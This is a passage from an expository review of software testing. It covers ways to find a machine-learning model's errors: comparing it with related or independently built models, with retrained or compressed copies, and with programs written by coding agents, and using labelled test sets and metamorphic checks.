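A random guess among 1,000 categories would be right 0.1 per cent of the time, so the method clearly works. On real models it is good enough to produce a shortlist for a person to check. But 71 models is a tiny collection, and the researchers could not try a million, which would have taken 4 billion runs. They can cut the number of runs by about two-thirds by showing each model only some of the photographs and estimating the missing scores, much as a film service predicts ratings for films a viewer has not seen. Storage is not a problem, because the lists for their own 1,500 models take up only 1.4 gigabytes, even with 8,000 photographs,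 compared with 400 gigabytes for the models themselves.

COCO has no medical pictures, so a hospital looking for a second skin-cancer classifier would need a different set of photographs. A match on "dog" also doesn't show how accurately the model recognizes dogs or whether its other categories fit the tester's task. If the query is an output of the model under test, the search favours models that respond to pictures in the same way, so models related to the one under test probably rank near the top.

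### Model lakes

Pal and colleagues proposed managing such repositories as "model lakes", named after data lakes, which are large stores of mixed files that companies search for useful tables. Pal and colleagues distinguish a model's history (its training data and training method), its internals (its architecture and parameters) and its behaviour. A search could use whichever of these is available. They also described the task of identifying which models were made from which others. Their paper was a research agenda, and parts of it have since been built.

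*ModelTables* collects over 90,000 tables about more than 60,000 models, taken from model cards, code pages and papers. It links models whose papers cite each other, models that derive from one another according to their developers, and models that share a training dataset. A tester would use the last two kinds of link mainly to rule candidates out. Similar tables are a poor substitute when developers have recorded no such link. When Dong and colleagues searched for tables with matching columns, the first result came from a model linked by descent only 31.3 per cent of the time.

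*Diversed Model Discovery via Structured Table Discovery* (Dong and Miller, 2026) addresses the lack of variety in model search results. Models from one developer often have nearly identical descriptions, so a text search tends to return many members of one dominant family. The paper's method takes the tables from the model card of the best text match, looks for other tables with matching columns, and returns one model per table. On 597 queries, it found more distinct relevant facts than text search when the list was limited to five models, but the advantage shrank with ten. The number of facts, such as benchmark scores, is also a loose guide to variety, because a single model card supplied 134 of them for one query.

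*ModelLakeFishing* (Liu, Dong and Miller, October 2026) describes the largest system so far, which searches 3,016,439 models without running any of them. The user names a dataset and a task, and the system represents this query and the models as points in one space. It has learned from model descriptions, lines of descent and 247,803 recorded test results to place promising models close to the query. It fetches the 1,000 nearest models and reranks them by their past scores on the same kind of task. A typical lookup takes 0.75 milliseconds, and the best model on record was among the top ten for 29.7 per cent of queries. In one of the tests, ranking by downloads never put the best model in the top ten.

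Speed matters little to a tester who searches once. Scoring all three million models raised the success rate to 31.7 per cent and took only about 6 milliseconds, though Liu and colleagues timed a slightly different set of steps. The scarcity of evidence is a bigger obstacle, since at least 92 per cent of the models have no recorded result. The dataset must also be one that the system already includes, so a company with private data has to name the most similar public dataset and hope that the ranking still applies. The system is also designed to find accurate models, and studies of shared errors suggest that accurate language models are the most likely to make the same mistakes.

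### Comparing weights

A search does not show whether a candidate is related to the model under test, and documentation is not a reliable guide either. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found strong evidence that researchers had been using an open model, Pythia-2.8b-deduped, whose documentation was wrong. The model was documented as trained on data with duplicates removed, but it seems to have been trained on the version that still contained them.

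If the tester has both models' weights (parameters), a statistical test can determine whether one model descends from the other. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, rely on the arbitrary numbering of a network's neurons. Training starts from random weights, so if two separately started networks both develop a neuron that responds to French words, it might be number 17 in one and number 402 in the other. Fine-tuning changes the weights but leaves each neuron in its place.

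The test takes one layer from each model and pairs up the neurons whose weights are most alike. In related models, each neuron pairs with the one in the same position in the other model, whereas in unrelated models the pairing is random. With only ten neurons, a random pairing would match every position once in 3,628,800 tries, and real layers have thousands of neurons. The test measures how closely the pairing follows the original order and converts this into a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would match at least as well by chance. It then combines the p-values from all the layers.

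Zhu and colleagues tried this test on 21 language models with the same architecture, which form 210 pairs, 69 of them related. All 69 related pairs had p-values of practically zero. One model, Llemma, had received further training equal to 37.5 per cent of its ancestor's original training, and the test still detected the relationship. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the company Mistral, derives from Meta's Llama 2.

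Someone hiding a model's origin can defeat this test by shuffling the neurons, which doesn't change the outputs. Zhu and colleagues therefore made a second version for networks in which each neuron multiplies two signals. It pairs one model's neurons with the other's twice, once by the first signal and once by the second. If the models are related, the two pairings agree, whatever order the neurons are in. It also works on models with different architectures and can identify which layers one model took from another. It lacks the first version's mathematical guarantee, but on 141 pairs of unrelated models its results behaved like proper p-values.

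The test's definition of "independent" is a problem for testers. Zhu and colleagues count two models as independent if they started from different random weights, even if both learned from the same data or one was distilled from the other (trained to imitate its outputs). To check that the test behaves this way, they trained two copies of OLMo on the same dataset, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. They ran four tests at each of four stages of training. Only one of the 16 p-values was below 0.05, about what chance would produce, so the copies passed as independent.

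Passing the test therefore does not establish that two models' errors are independent. The networks that Jiang and Baek studied, which differed only in their random seeds, would pass it, although two such networks can share half their errors on a yes-or-no task. A distilled model may share even more errors with the original, since its training rewards it for repeating the original's answers, including the wrong ones. The test is useful for excluding candidates, because a model that fails it either started as a copy of the other or shares an ancestor with it.

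### Comparing outputs

Many commercial models can be used only over the internet, so outsiders have no weights to compare. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) use only outputs to test whether one model was derived from another. They send two models the same random prompts and count how often both choose the same next token. The prompts must not have an obvious continuation. "To be or not to" would be useless, because nearly every model continues with "be".

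Unrelated models sometimes agree, so the researchers also measure how often the suspected descendant agrees with a set of control models. They report descent only if it agrees with the suspected parent significantly more often than with any control.

On two benchmarks with over 600 models in total, using 3,000 prompts per model, the test found 80 to 90 per cent of the relationships of descent that existed (the recall), and 90 to 95 per cent of those it reported were real (the precision). Choosing prompts on which the known models differ most gave similar results with only 500 prompts. More prompts are not always better, because the test starts to detect weak resemblances between unrelated models. The choice of controls matters more. With four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55 per cent on one benchmark and below 10 per cent on the other, which had more varied models.

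Kuditipudi and colleagues found a case where the method fails. They measured how often several models agree with Pythia-1.4b.

| Model | Relation to Pythia-1.4b | Same next token |
|---|---|---|
| First fine-tuned version | Descendant | 82.1% |
| Second fine-tuned version | Descendant | 77.1% |
| Pythia-1.4b-deduped | Trained separately on nearly the same data | 79.8% |
| Ten control models | Unrelated | 48.8 to 64.5% |

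The separately trained model agrees with Pythia-1.4b more often than one of Pythia-1.4b's real descendants does, and the test would wrongly report it as a relative. Kuditipudi and colleagues used passages from the Pythia training data as prompts, which may have made the two models look more alike than random prompts would have.

Their own test relies on a language model assigning slightly higher probability to examples from late in its training than to early ones, a pattern that models derived from it inherit. If a suspect model assigns higher probability to the later examples, it probably derives from the model that was trained on them in that order. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models. Running the test requires knowing the order of the training data, which usually only the developer knows. The researchers estimate that testing a model such as GPT-4.1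 mini over the internet would cost $179.20. This test, too, treats models trained on the same data in a different order as independent.

Wrongly reporting that one model was derived from another is serious in a licensing dispute but matters much less to a tester, because a model that behaves like the one under test is a doubtful comparison model whether or not the two are related. The agreement rate may therefore be more useful for choosing comparison models than the verdict about ancestry. It is still only a hint, since Tieman and Markou found that the resemblance between two models' free-form texts predicts their shared errors only weakly.

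### Choosing a comparison model

Shared errors have to be measured on the task itself. Suppose a hotel chain has fine-tuned an open language model, A, to mark guest reviews as favourable or unfavourable. It has 20,000 unlabelled reviews and wants to find A's mistakes. (All the figures about the hotel chain are invented.)

The tester begins by defining the task and the output format. She leaves out mixed reviews, such as "Lovely room, terrible breakfast", because they have no obvious label. Some candidate models will output one to five stars, so she also needs a rule for labeling three stars. This work takes an afternoon and prevents many disagreements in which neither model is wrong.

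She then searches for candidates by combining a text search, a search for similar tables and a ranking by past scores on a public dataset of reviews, because each kind of search misses some models. The searches take seconds, but reading the model cards takes two days. She picks 30 candidates, six of which fail to load.

Next, she removes related models. Eleven of the remaining 24 candidates have cards that list the same base model as A, and the weight test identifies two more whose cards don't mention it. The last eleven fall into four families, and she keeps one model from each: B, C, D and E. A and the 24 candidates form 300 pairs, but a computer compares them, so most of the work is downloading the files. For rented models she would need the output test instead, with 500 to 3,000 prompts for each model and each control.

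Removing relatives of A can discard a useful model. In Kim and colleagues' study, models with the same base architecture gave matching wrong answers only modestly more often, so some relatives of A may share fewer errors with it than some unrelated models do. But removing them requires no labels, and it leaves fewer candidates to tell apart with a small labelled sample.

The tester now labels 400 randomly chosen reviews, which takes just over an hour at ten seconds each. A is wrong on 40 of them.

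| Candidate | Wrong on | Errors shared with A | A's errors exposed | Disagreements with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 36 | 26 | 14 | 24 |
| C | 44 | 12 | 28 | 60 |
| D | 48 | 20 | 20 | 48 |
| E | 100 | 14 | 26 | 112 |

E is too inaccurate. It exposes fewer of A's errors than C and causes nearly twice as many disagreements. B is the most accurate candidate and passed the weight test, but it repeats 26 of A's 40 errors, perhaps because both models learned from the same public reviews. C shares the fewest errors with A, though still more than the four or five that independence would predict. (With more categories, or to compare pairs of models with different accuracies, she could use a measure such as CAPA.)

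She keeps C because adding D would expose only three of the 12 errors that A and C share, and would add 21 disagreements to label. C exposes 70 per cent of A's errors in the sample, but there are only 40 of them, so the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. Part of C's lead may also be luck, since she picked the best of four, and a fresh sample would give a fairer estimate.

On all 20,000 reviews, A and C should disagree about 3,000 times. Labelling those disagreements would take more than eight hours and expose about 1,400 of A's 2,000 or so errors. Labelling B's roughly 1,200 disagreements with A would expose about 700. If the tester had time for only 1,200 labels, B would be better, because 58 per cent of its disagreements with A are errors by A, compared with 47 per cent for C. The model that overlaps least with A is best only if she can label most of the disagreements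 it produces.

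## Making a second version instead of finding one

A model owner who can't find a comparable model can still make one, because they have the training data, the training program and the finished model. Pei and colleagues trained twelve of DeepXplore's fifteen networks themselves.

A second version exposes a fault only if it lacks that fault, so its value depends on what the owner changes. If classifier A learned from its training photographs to mistake clowns for cars, a new network trained on the same photographs will probably make the same mistake, but one trained on somebody else's photographs might not.

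### Training the model again

The smallest change is a new random seed. If the two versions disagree about a photograph, the training data did not determine the answer, and A's output was partly luck. If they agree, the answer is stable but may still be wrong.

Engineers call these changes in answers between versions prediction churn. They mostly try to prevent it, because it can disrupt other systems that rely on the model. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) mentions a large body of work on reducing it. But if a training technique makes two versions agree more often without making them more accurate, comparing them when testing exposes fewer errors.

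Churn can affect many inputs. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) examines sets of similarly accurate models that differ in the random parts of their training. The "ambiguity" of a set, roughly the share of inputs on which its models do not all agree, reached about 50 per cent. An input counts if even one model gives a different answer, so any two models disagree far less often. A fairly small subset of the models showed most of the variety, which suggests that a tester needs only a few retrained versions.

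The owner can also change the training examples. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) separates the churn this causes from the churn caused by a new seed, and describes medical researchers who retrained prediction models on 1,000 bootstrap samples. A bootstrap sample is the same size as the original data but is drawn from it at random with repeats allowed, so it leaves out about 37 per cent of the original examples. If one mislabelled photograph causes an error in A, about a third of the retrained versions are trained without it, and some of them may get the answer right. But if the labellers made the same mistake throughout the data, every sample contains it. The clown is the same kind of problem, because most red things are cars in every sample.

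In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) measured how much different changes matter. They compared 82 image classifiers with ResNet-50, a standard network for general photographs, by counting the photographs that exactly one model in each pair got right. They mostly used models with accuracies between 74 and 78 per cent, so that differences in ability would not explain the results.

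A new seed made the least difference. The count rose when the researchers changed the training settings, and rose further with a new architecture, a new training objective and new training data, in that order. Only two of the models differed in objective alone, so the objective's place in the order is uncertain. The changes that require the least from an owner are therefore also the least useful for exposing errors.

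The model most unlike ResNet-50 was ALIGN, which learned to match pictures with captions from a separate, very large collection. ResNet-50 was 76.5 per cent accurate and ALIGN 75.5 per cent, but combining their outputs gave 83.4 per cent. The combination therefore corrected ResNet-50's errors on at least 6.9 per cent of the photographs, and ALIGN almost certainly gave different answers from ResNet-50 on those. Comparing the two models would thus expose at least 29 per cent of ResNet-50's errors, and probably many more. However, few owners could build a model like ALIGN for this purpose.

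### Compressed copies

Many owners already have a compressed copy of their model for phones and other small devices. Companies often make such copies by quantization, which stores each parameter in fewer bits.

Such copies rarely disagree with the original on ordinary inputs. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) lists three image classifiers whose 8-bit copies gave a different answer on at most 62 of 10,000 test pictures. The paper's tool, DFLARE, searches for more disagreements by altering a seed picture step by step, favouring changes that widen the gap between the two models' outputs or produce outputs unlike any earlier ones. In tests on 21 pairs of models, it found a disagreement for every seed, after about half a second and 25 queries on average.

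Tian and colleagues treat any difference between the copy's answer and the original's as a fault in the copy. They also trained a small program to restore the original's answers, which removed up to 48 per cent of the differences. This is reasonable if the aim is a faithful copy, but the program will also restore the original's mistakes.

Accuracy figures don't show whether a copy is faithful. If the original and the copy each answer 75 per cent of questions correctly, as in an example from *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026), the copy may get right all the questions the original did, or only two-thirds of them. In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) therefore counted how many answers changed between right and wrong when they compressed language models. The table shows their results for 4-bit copies on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge with two options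 per question. The last column can be calculated from the others.

| Model | Original's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Answers changed | Original's errors exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teuken-7B | 68.9% | 68.7% | 4.8% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.3% | 77.2% | 4.1% | 9% |
| Mistral-7B | 78.8% | 76.9% | 4.1% | 5% |

For Llama, the copy's accuracy fell by only 0.1 points, so nearly as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The original was wrong on 22.7 per cent of questions, and about 2 per cent of all answers became right, so the copy repeated about 91 per cent of the original's errors. Labelling the questions that the two versions answered differently would still find about twice as many errors per label as labelling random ones, but those questions would soon run out.

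In an extreme case, comparing a model with its compressed copies exposes no errors. Two smaller models, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, answered "true" to every question in BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test, and so did all their compressed copies, even those compressed to 2 bits. The copies never disagreed with the originals, although all of them were wrong on 37.8 per cent of the questions.

Qamar and colleagues recommend comparing the probabilities that the two models give to every possible next token v, using the total variation distance

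TVD = ½ Σᵥ |P(v) − Q(v)|,

where P belongs to the original and Q to the copy. For the Teuken copy in the table, the distance was 0.56, although accuracy had barely moved. This measure detects much more of what compression changed, but, as the researchers acknowledge, it doesn't show whether either model is correct.

### A mirror of the model

*SynEva* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proposes making a second version to answer the narrower question of whether what a model learned from its training data still works on new data. Its method builds a "mirror" program that imitates the trained model's behaviour on the training data. The mirror learns from the model's outputs rather than the correct labels, so it also copies the model's mistakes.

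SynEva treats the model as a program with branches, points where it can go one way or another. For each branch, it trains a small classifier to predict the direction from the values of the variables at that point and at the two previous steps. The mirror built from these classifiers behaves almost exactly like the model on the training data, but the two may not agree on other data. If they also behave alike on new data, Qin and colleagues conclude that the new data resemble the training data.

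SynEva compares the two programs on each input by recording the set of branches each one takes (K for the model, M for the mirror) and calculating |K ∩ M| / |K ∪ M|. If each takes four branches and three are the same, the result is 3/5, or 0.6. It does the same for pairs of successive branches, averages the two figures, and averages the results over all inputs.

Qin and colleagues tried this on four datasets with five variants of K-means, a simple method that sorts data into groups. They measured how far each variant's accuracy fell from the training data to the new data. This drop had a correlation of −0.81 with the similarity score, so a low score was a good warning that accuracy had dropped. But they made the "new" data by splitting each dataset at random, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with data such as pictures from a different camera. They left neural networks for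 later work.

A model can have a high similarity score and still be inaccurate. One variant got 82.5 per cent of the new data right and scored 86.7 per cent for similarity. Another got only 42.2 per cent right but scored 85.5 per cent for similarity, because it had been almost as bad on the training data. Across all 20 combinations in the published results, the correlation between similarity and accuracy on the new data is only about 0.4.

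### Forty-eight programs from coding agents

Retrained, compressed and mirror versions all derive from the same data or the same model. When software has a written specification, somebody can instead write a new program from it without seeing the old one. This now takes little effort with coding agents, which are language models that write, run and correct programs.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment with agents in place of students. It used five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with 23 models between them, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model wrote the missile-launch program in Pascal, Python and Rust, which made 69 combinations. The agents received the original specification, 15 worked examples and a function for comparing numbers.

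As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 random tests, and 48 did. In the other 21 attempts, 12 agents never delivered the required program, 5 programs crashed at once and 4 gave a wrong output. Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 programs on the same million random inputs and checked the results against a reference program.

Twenty-seven programs never failed, and the rest did not fail independently. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if failures were independent. Knight and Leveson's z statistic was 29.2. Using different languages did little to prevent shared failures. Among pairs of failing programs in different languages, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs. So did 87 of 158 pairs from different agent systems, compared with 34 of 52 pairs from the same system.

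Most of the failures came from two of the fifteen conditions the program has to check, which depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, when they should have calculated the smallest circle that encloses them, which can be much smaller. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) lie almost in a line, so the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle centred on (5, 0) with a radius of 5 encloses them. If the given radius is 6, the points fit, but a program that uses the larger circle calculates that they don't.

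The two circles are the same for a triangle with no angle above 90 degrees, which may be why the mistake is easy to make. The error changed the final results on very few inputs, so 200 random tests had only about an 8 per cent chance of including one of those inputs.

Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits two other conditions, where the specification doesn't say which of two angles to compare and rounding makes the choice matter. It is less convincing for the circle condition, because "fits inside a circle" has only one reasonable meaning. There, the agents seem to have shared a gap in their knowledge of geometry, much as Knight and Leveson's students did.

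### What voting removed and what it left

Ron and colleagues also formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and counted how often a majority of each group failed.

| Failures in a million inputs | Single programs | Votes of three |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 387 | 131 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |
| 95th percentile | 429 | 419 |
| 99th percentile | 6,004 | 419 |
| Worst | 10,469 | 419 |

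The repeated 419 comes from the shared mistake. The published counts fit exactly if 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs and two others share ten failures of their own. A group of three programs fails on an input when at least two of its members do. Of all the possible groups, 5,406 contain two or three of the 18 programs, and 46 contain the other pair. These add up to 5,452, the number of groups that ever failed, and their failures averaged over all possible groups come to the reported 130.99.

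The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs. Voting removed about 10,000 of these failures, because no other program shared them, but it could not remove the other 419 when a second member of the group had the same fault. No group failed on more than 419 inputs, and nearly every group that failed at all failed on exactly 419.

The fall in the mean number of failures from 387 to 131 overstates the benefit of voting. The worst program accounts for more than half of all the failures, and without it the mean for single programs would be about 173. Voting did little about the shared fault, which affects 37.5 per cent of single programs and 31 per cent of groups. A user who knew that Codex was the best agent system would not have needed a vote, since none of the eleven Codex programs that passed the first 200 tests failed afterwards.

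These programs are more useful for testing than for voting, because one program that disagrees is enough to alert the tester. Suppose the program under test is one of the 18. If the tester compares it with one other program chosen at random, the tester misses the fault in 17 of 47 cases, because the other program has it too. With two comparison programs, the tester misses it only if both have it, which happens 13 per cent of the time. With three, the figure is 4 per cent. The tester needs enough inputs to include one of the 419, and then has to read the specification to see which program is right.

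### Measuring independence over many problems

The 1986 specification is a single, well-known problem, and agents may have seen solutions to it in their training data. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) used 224 programming-contest problems. Twelve models wrote five solutions to each problem for every combination of five languages and three prompt styles, about 200,000 programs in all. The researchers discarded the 41 per cent that failed three basic tests.

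Their method compares two programs at a time. If the programs fail Fᵢ and Fⱼ of T tests, independence predicts FᵢFⱼ/T shared failures. The score is the number of standard deviations by which the observed number O exceeds this:

Z = (O − FᵢFⱼ/T) / √[ FᵢFⱼ(T − Fᵢ)(T − Fⱼ) / (T²(T − 1)) ].

For example, if two programs each fail four of ten tests and their failures are independent, they share 1.6 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8. If they fail the same four tests, Z is (4 − 1.6)/0.8 = 3. Because the formula uses each program's own number of failures, two bad programs don't get a high score merely for failing often.

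The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. The formula assumes that all tests are equally hard, so part of the excess may exist only because some tests are hard for everyone. The researchers scored the edge cases separately to reduce this effect.

Nogueira and colleagues also calculated how much of the possible benefit of voting remained by dividing the actual gain in reliability by the gain that independent failures would have produced. They counted a program as reliable if it passed every test for its problem. Single programs were reliable 88 per cent of the time, votes of three 90 per cent and votes of five 91 per cent.

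| Versions in the vote | Share of possible gain, all combinations | Same model | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

Changing the language helped a little and changing the prompt hardly helped, so an owner who wants varied programs will gain most from varying the model. The best pair of models for this purpose, GPT-OSS and Gemini-2.0-flash, achieved 0.59 of the possible gain with three versions. But no combination was more reliable than the best single model, GPT-OSS, which reached 98 per cent alone. The most reliable pair, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 97 per cent. The study did not include the largest models of its time, so these reliability figures may not apply to them.

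The researchers then read about 650 faulty programs to find the causes. For one problem, which depends on how values are arranged on a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most had the same underlying fault of relying on overall quantities, such as grid size, and ignoring the arrangement. Nogueira and colleagues regard this variety as an illusion of diversity. The variety is still useful for testing, because two programs that fail on different inputs will disagree on some of them, which exposes the fault even though both have it.

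### Generated programs as pseudo-oracles

Several recent tools use generated programs to check code in this way. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a survey, describes two. Nexus runs draft tests against a program written by a language model for the same task, then uses the results to revise the tests. TrickCatcher has a language model write variants of the program under test and a script that generates inputs. It runs the target and the variants on these inputs, and takes the most common output among the variants that disagree with the target as the expected answer.

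This rule deliberately favors answers that differ from the target's. Suppose the target and three variants output 7, while two other variants output 8. An ordinary vote would accept 7, but TrickCatcher takes 8 as the expected answer. It can therefore catch a fault that most of the variants share, such as the circle mistake when only a minority of them get the geometry right. It will also raise a false alarm whenever a few variants make the same mistake and the target is correct.

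*Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) compares candidate programs that a language model has written from one prompt and chooses among them. The paper treats agreement as a sign that the candidates are probably correct. This inference is weak if all the candidates come from one model, because such programs' failures overlapped strongly in Nogueira and colleagues' study. If the prompt is ambiguous, the candidates may also all implement the same wrong reading. When candidates disagree, *BACE* keeps both outputs as rival tests, but it too needs at least one candidate to differ.

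### When there is no specification

A generated program is useful because its author can write it from the specification alone, without using the program under test or its data. But Ben Braiek and Khomh (2018) note that most learned models have no complete specification.

An owner could ask a coding agent for a second classifier of cars and faces. With no rules to follow, the agent would write a training program and run it on the owner's labelled photographs. The retrained model might have a new architecture, but it would probably still mistake the clown for a car. A model trained on a public collection of photographs might avoid that mistake, but there may be no such collection for cracks in turbine blades.

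Some learned models do have a specification. For example, engineers sometimes train a neural network to predict the result of a slow physics calculation. An agent can write the calculation from the published equations, and a tester can then check the network against it on as many inputs as the computing budget allows.

For tasks that call for judgement, a language model can serve as the second version by applying written rules, such as a company's rules for deciding which customer complaints are urgent. But such rules leave much to interpretation, and the language models that judged answers against OpenAI's Model Spec often disagreed. A disagreement between versions may therefore come from the wording of the rules, in which case a person has to decide what the rules should mean before anyone can say which version is wrong.

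## Comparison with labelled test sets and heuristic checks

The owner of a classifier that detects cracks in turbine blades may be unable to find a comparable model or make a useful one. The owner can still pay people to label a test set or, more cheaply, run heuristic checks for signs of trouble in the classifier's behaviour, such as an answer that changes when it shouldn't. Both options are also worth considering when comparison models are available, because the three methods miss different faults.

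### How many labels a test needs

A random sample of labelled inputs measures the error rate directly, whatever causes the errors. If the tester expects an error rate of p and wants to be within a margin E at 95 per cent confidence, the number of labels needed is

n = 1.96² p(1 − p) / E².

To estimate an error rate of 5 per cent to within 1 percentage point,

n = 3.8416 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² ≈ 1,825.

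Labelling 1,825 photographs of cars and faces takes about five hours at ten seconds each. Labelling the same number of turbine blades takes about 150 hours if an engineer needs five minutes to examine each one. Halving the margin of error from one percentage point to half a point quadruples the number of labels needed, to about 7,300.

Some labels can only come from experts, who are scarce. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives the example of clinical summaries, which only people with medical training can assess. *EuroExec* (2026), which used experts to grade language models' answers to executive decision tasks, notes that a new group of experts would give somewhat different grades. Once the original group is unavailable, adding newer models therefore means repeating much of the study. This problem is specific to graded answers. If a photograph has one right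 label, the test set's owner can reuse that label for every later model.

Random samples also tend to miss rare inputs. If one photograph in 10,000 shows a clown, 1,825 random photographs have only a 17 per cent chance of including one. For the same reason, it takes many labels to establish a very low error rate. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a model is wrong on fewer than one input in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000 labelled inputs, and the model must make no errors on them.

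Labels can be wrong too. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, studied the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, which other researchers had relabelled from scratch. According to the new annotations, 11.1 per cent of the original labels were wrong. Guo ran 103 classifiers on the photographs. A group of 66, all trained with ImageNet labels, unanimously got 1,892 photographs wrong according to the original labels. Of the 1,833 with a clear new annotation, 61 per cent had a wrong original label, and another 26 per cent had a right label but showed several objects. Only 11 per cent showed a single, correctly labelled object.

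When every model's output differs from a label, the label is often wrong, so comparable models are also useful for finding labels to recheck. Rechecking can be wrong too, since two separate relabellings of ImageNet agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86 per cent of the photographs.

Collecting more labels doesn't correct for labelling errors. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier is wrong on 5 per cent of inputs, and the labels are independently wrong on 2 per cent. The classifier will then seem to be wrong on 0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.02, or 6.8 per cent, of inputs, however large the test set.

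### Checking a model against itself

A metamorphic relation is a rule for how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. For example, sin(π − x) equals sin x. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.234 can still run a program on 1.234 and on π − 1.234, and if the results differ by more than rounding error, the program has a fault. T. Y. Chen proposed this kind of testing in 1998.

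For image classifiers, mirroring a photograph usually shouldn't change the label. Ahuja and colleagues show a publicly distributed model that recognized a white shark but labelled its mirror image a washbasin. Under other relations, the output should change. If a tester pastes a car into an empty part of a street scene, a program that counts objects should count more of them. When two answers violate a relation that does hold for that input, at least one of them is wrong, and both may be, as when two models disagree.

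Another check flags answers to which the model itself gave a low probability. This needs no extra runs, but it misses confident errors, and on MMLU it did worse than cross-model perplexity, which uses a second model. If a model is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right, and it is 60 per cent confident in each of 100 answers, about 40 of them are wrong, so the tester can review that group first. Gorbett and Jana therefore go a little too far in arguing that even a well-calibrated model can't detect its own errors, though the check doesn't flag the errors among answers with 99 per cent confidence.

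A tester can also ask a language model the same question several times. The model generates its words partly at random, so an answer that varies between runs is probably a guess.

### How DLFuzz compares a network with itself

DLFuzz, presented by Guo and colleagues in 2018, tests a single network using one metamorphic relation. It assumes that a change to the input too small to see shouldn't change the label.

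DLFuzz starts with an unlabelled picture, which the network puts in some class c. It then uses gradients to change the picture so as to increase

obj = Σᵢ pᵢ − p_c + λ Σⱼ nⱼ,

where p_c is the network's confidence in c, the pᵢ are its confidence in the next four most likely classes, and the nⱼ are the outputs of ten neurons chosen to raise neuron coverage. The first two terms push the picture towards another class. After each small change, DLFuzz runs the network again, and if the answer is no longer c, it saves the picture as a failure. A changed picture that raises coverage and still looks like the original becomes a starting point for further changes, so one original can lead to many failures.

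Guo and colleagues tested DLFuzz on six of DeepXplore's networks, three for digits and three for general photographs, with 20 pictures for each. On average, DLFuzz produced 4.4 times as many failures as DeepXplore, with changes about 90 per cent smaller and slightly higher neuron coverage. DLFuzz produced 89 failures on VGG-16, one of the photograph networks, while DeepXplore produced 13.

Comparing the number of failures each tool found is unfair to DeepXplore, because it moves on to the next picture as soon as it finds a disagreement. It could find at most 20 disagreements from 20 pictures, and on the digits it found all 20. Many of DLFuzz's extra failures are further variations of the same pictures and may have the same cause.

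The smaller changes are a more convincing advantage. Guo and colleagues looked at all 366 of DLFuzz's altered pictures and found none in which the object had changed, so a failure almost certainly meant a wrong answer. By contrast, people rejected 9 to 29 per cent of the pictures sampled from DiffGAN. However, the 366 pictures came from a small number of originals, so they aren't independent evidence.

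DLFuzz finds answers that change when the input is altered slightly. Suppose classifier A confidently labels a photograph of a clown as a car. It will probably give a slightly altered copy the same label. The two answers match, so the check passes although both are wrong.

A thorough search might still find a tiny change that makes A classify the clown as a face. But that failure would be little evidence that A's original answer was wrong, because DLFuzz can evidently change right answers as well as wrong ones. It produced about three failures per original picture on networks that classify most pictures correctly.

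The failures also reveal little about ordinary use, because a camera is unlikely to produce by chance the pattern of changes that DLFuzz searches for. They matter most when somebody might deliberately tamper with the input.

### What newer checks catch and miss

The largest test of metamorphic relations on language models is *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025). The researchers collected 191 relations from earlier papers and tried 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, all fairly old models now. Some relations require the answer to stay the same after a paraphrase, a typing error or an irrelevant extra sentence, while others require it to change, for instance after a negation. In about 560,000 tests, the relations failed 18 per cent of the time on average, with rates for individual relations ranging from 0 to 80 per cent.

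The questions came from labelled datasets, so the researchers could also check whether the model's answer to the original question was right. The figures are rounded shares of all tests.

| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation holds | 53% | 27% |
| Relation fails | 11% | 10% |

The original answer was wrong in about 37 per cent of tests. The relation failed in only 10 of every 37 such tests, so the checks missed nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers. The relation also failed in about a sixth of the tests where the original answer was right. In those cases the model may have answered the altered question wrongly, an error that can't be detected from a label for the original question. The researchers reasonably count detecting such errors as an advantage of the method.

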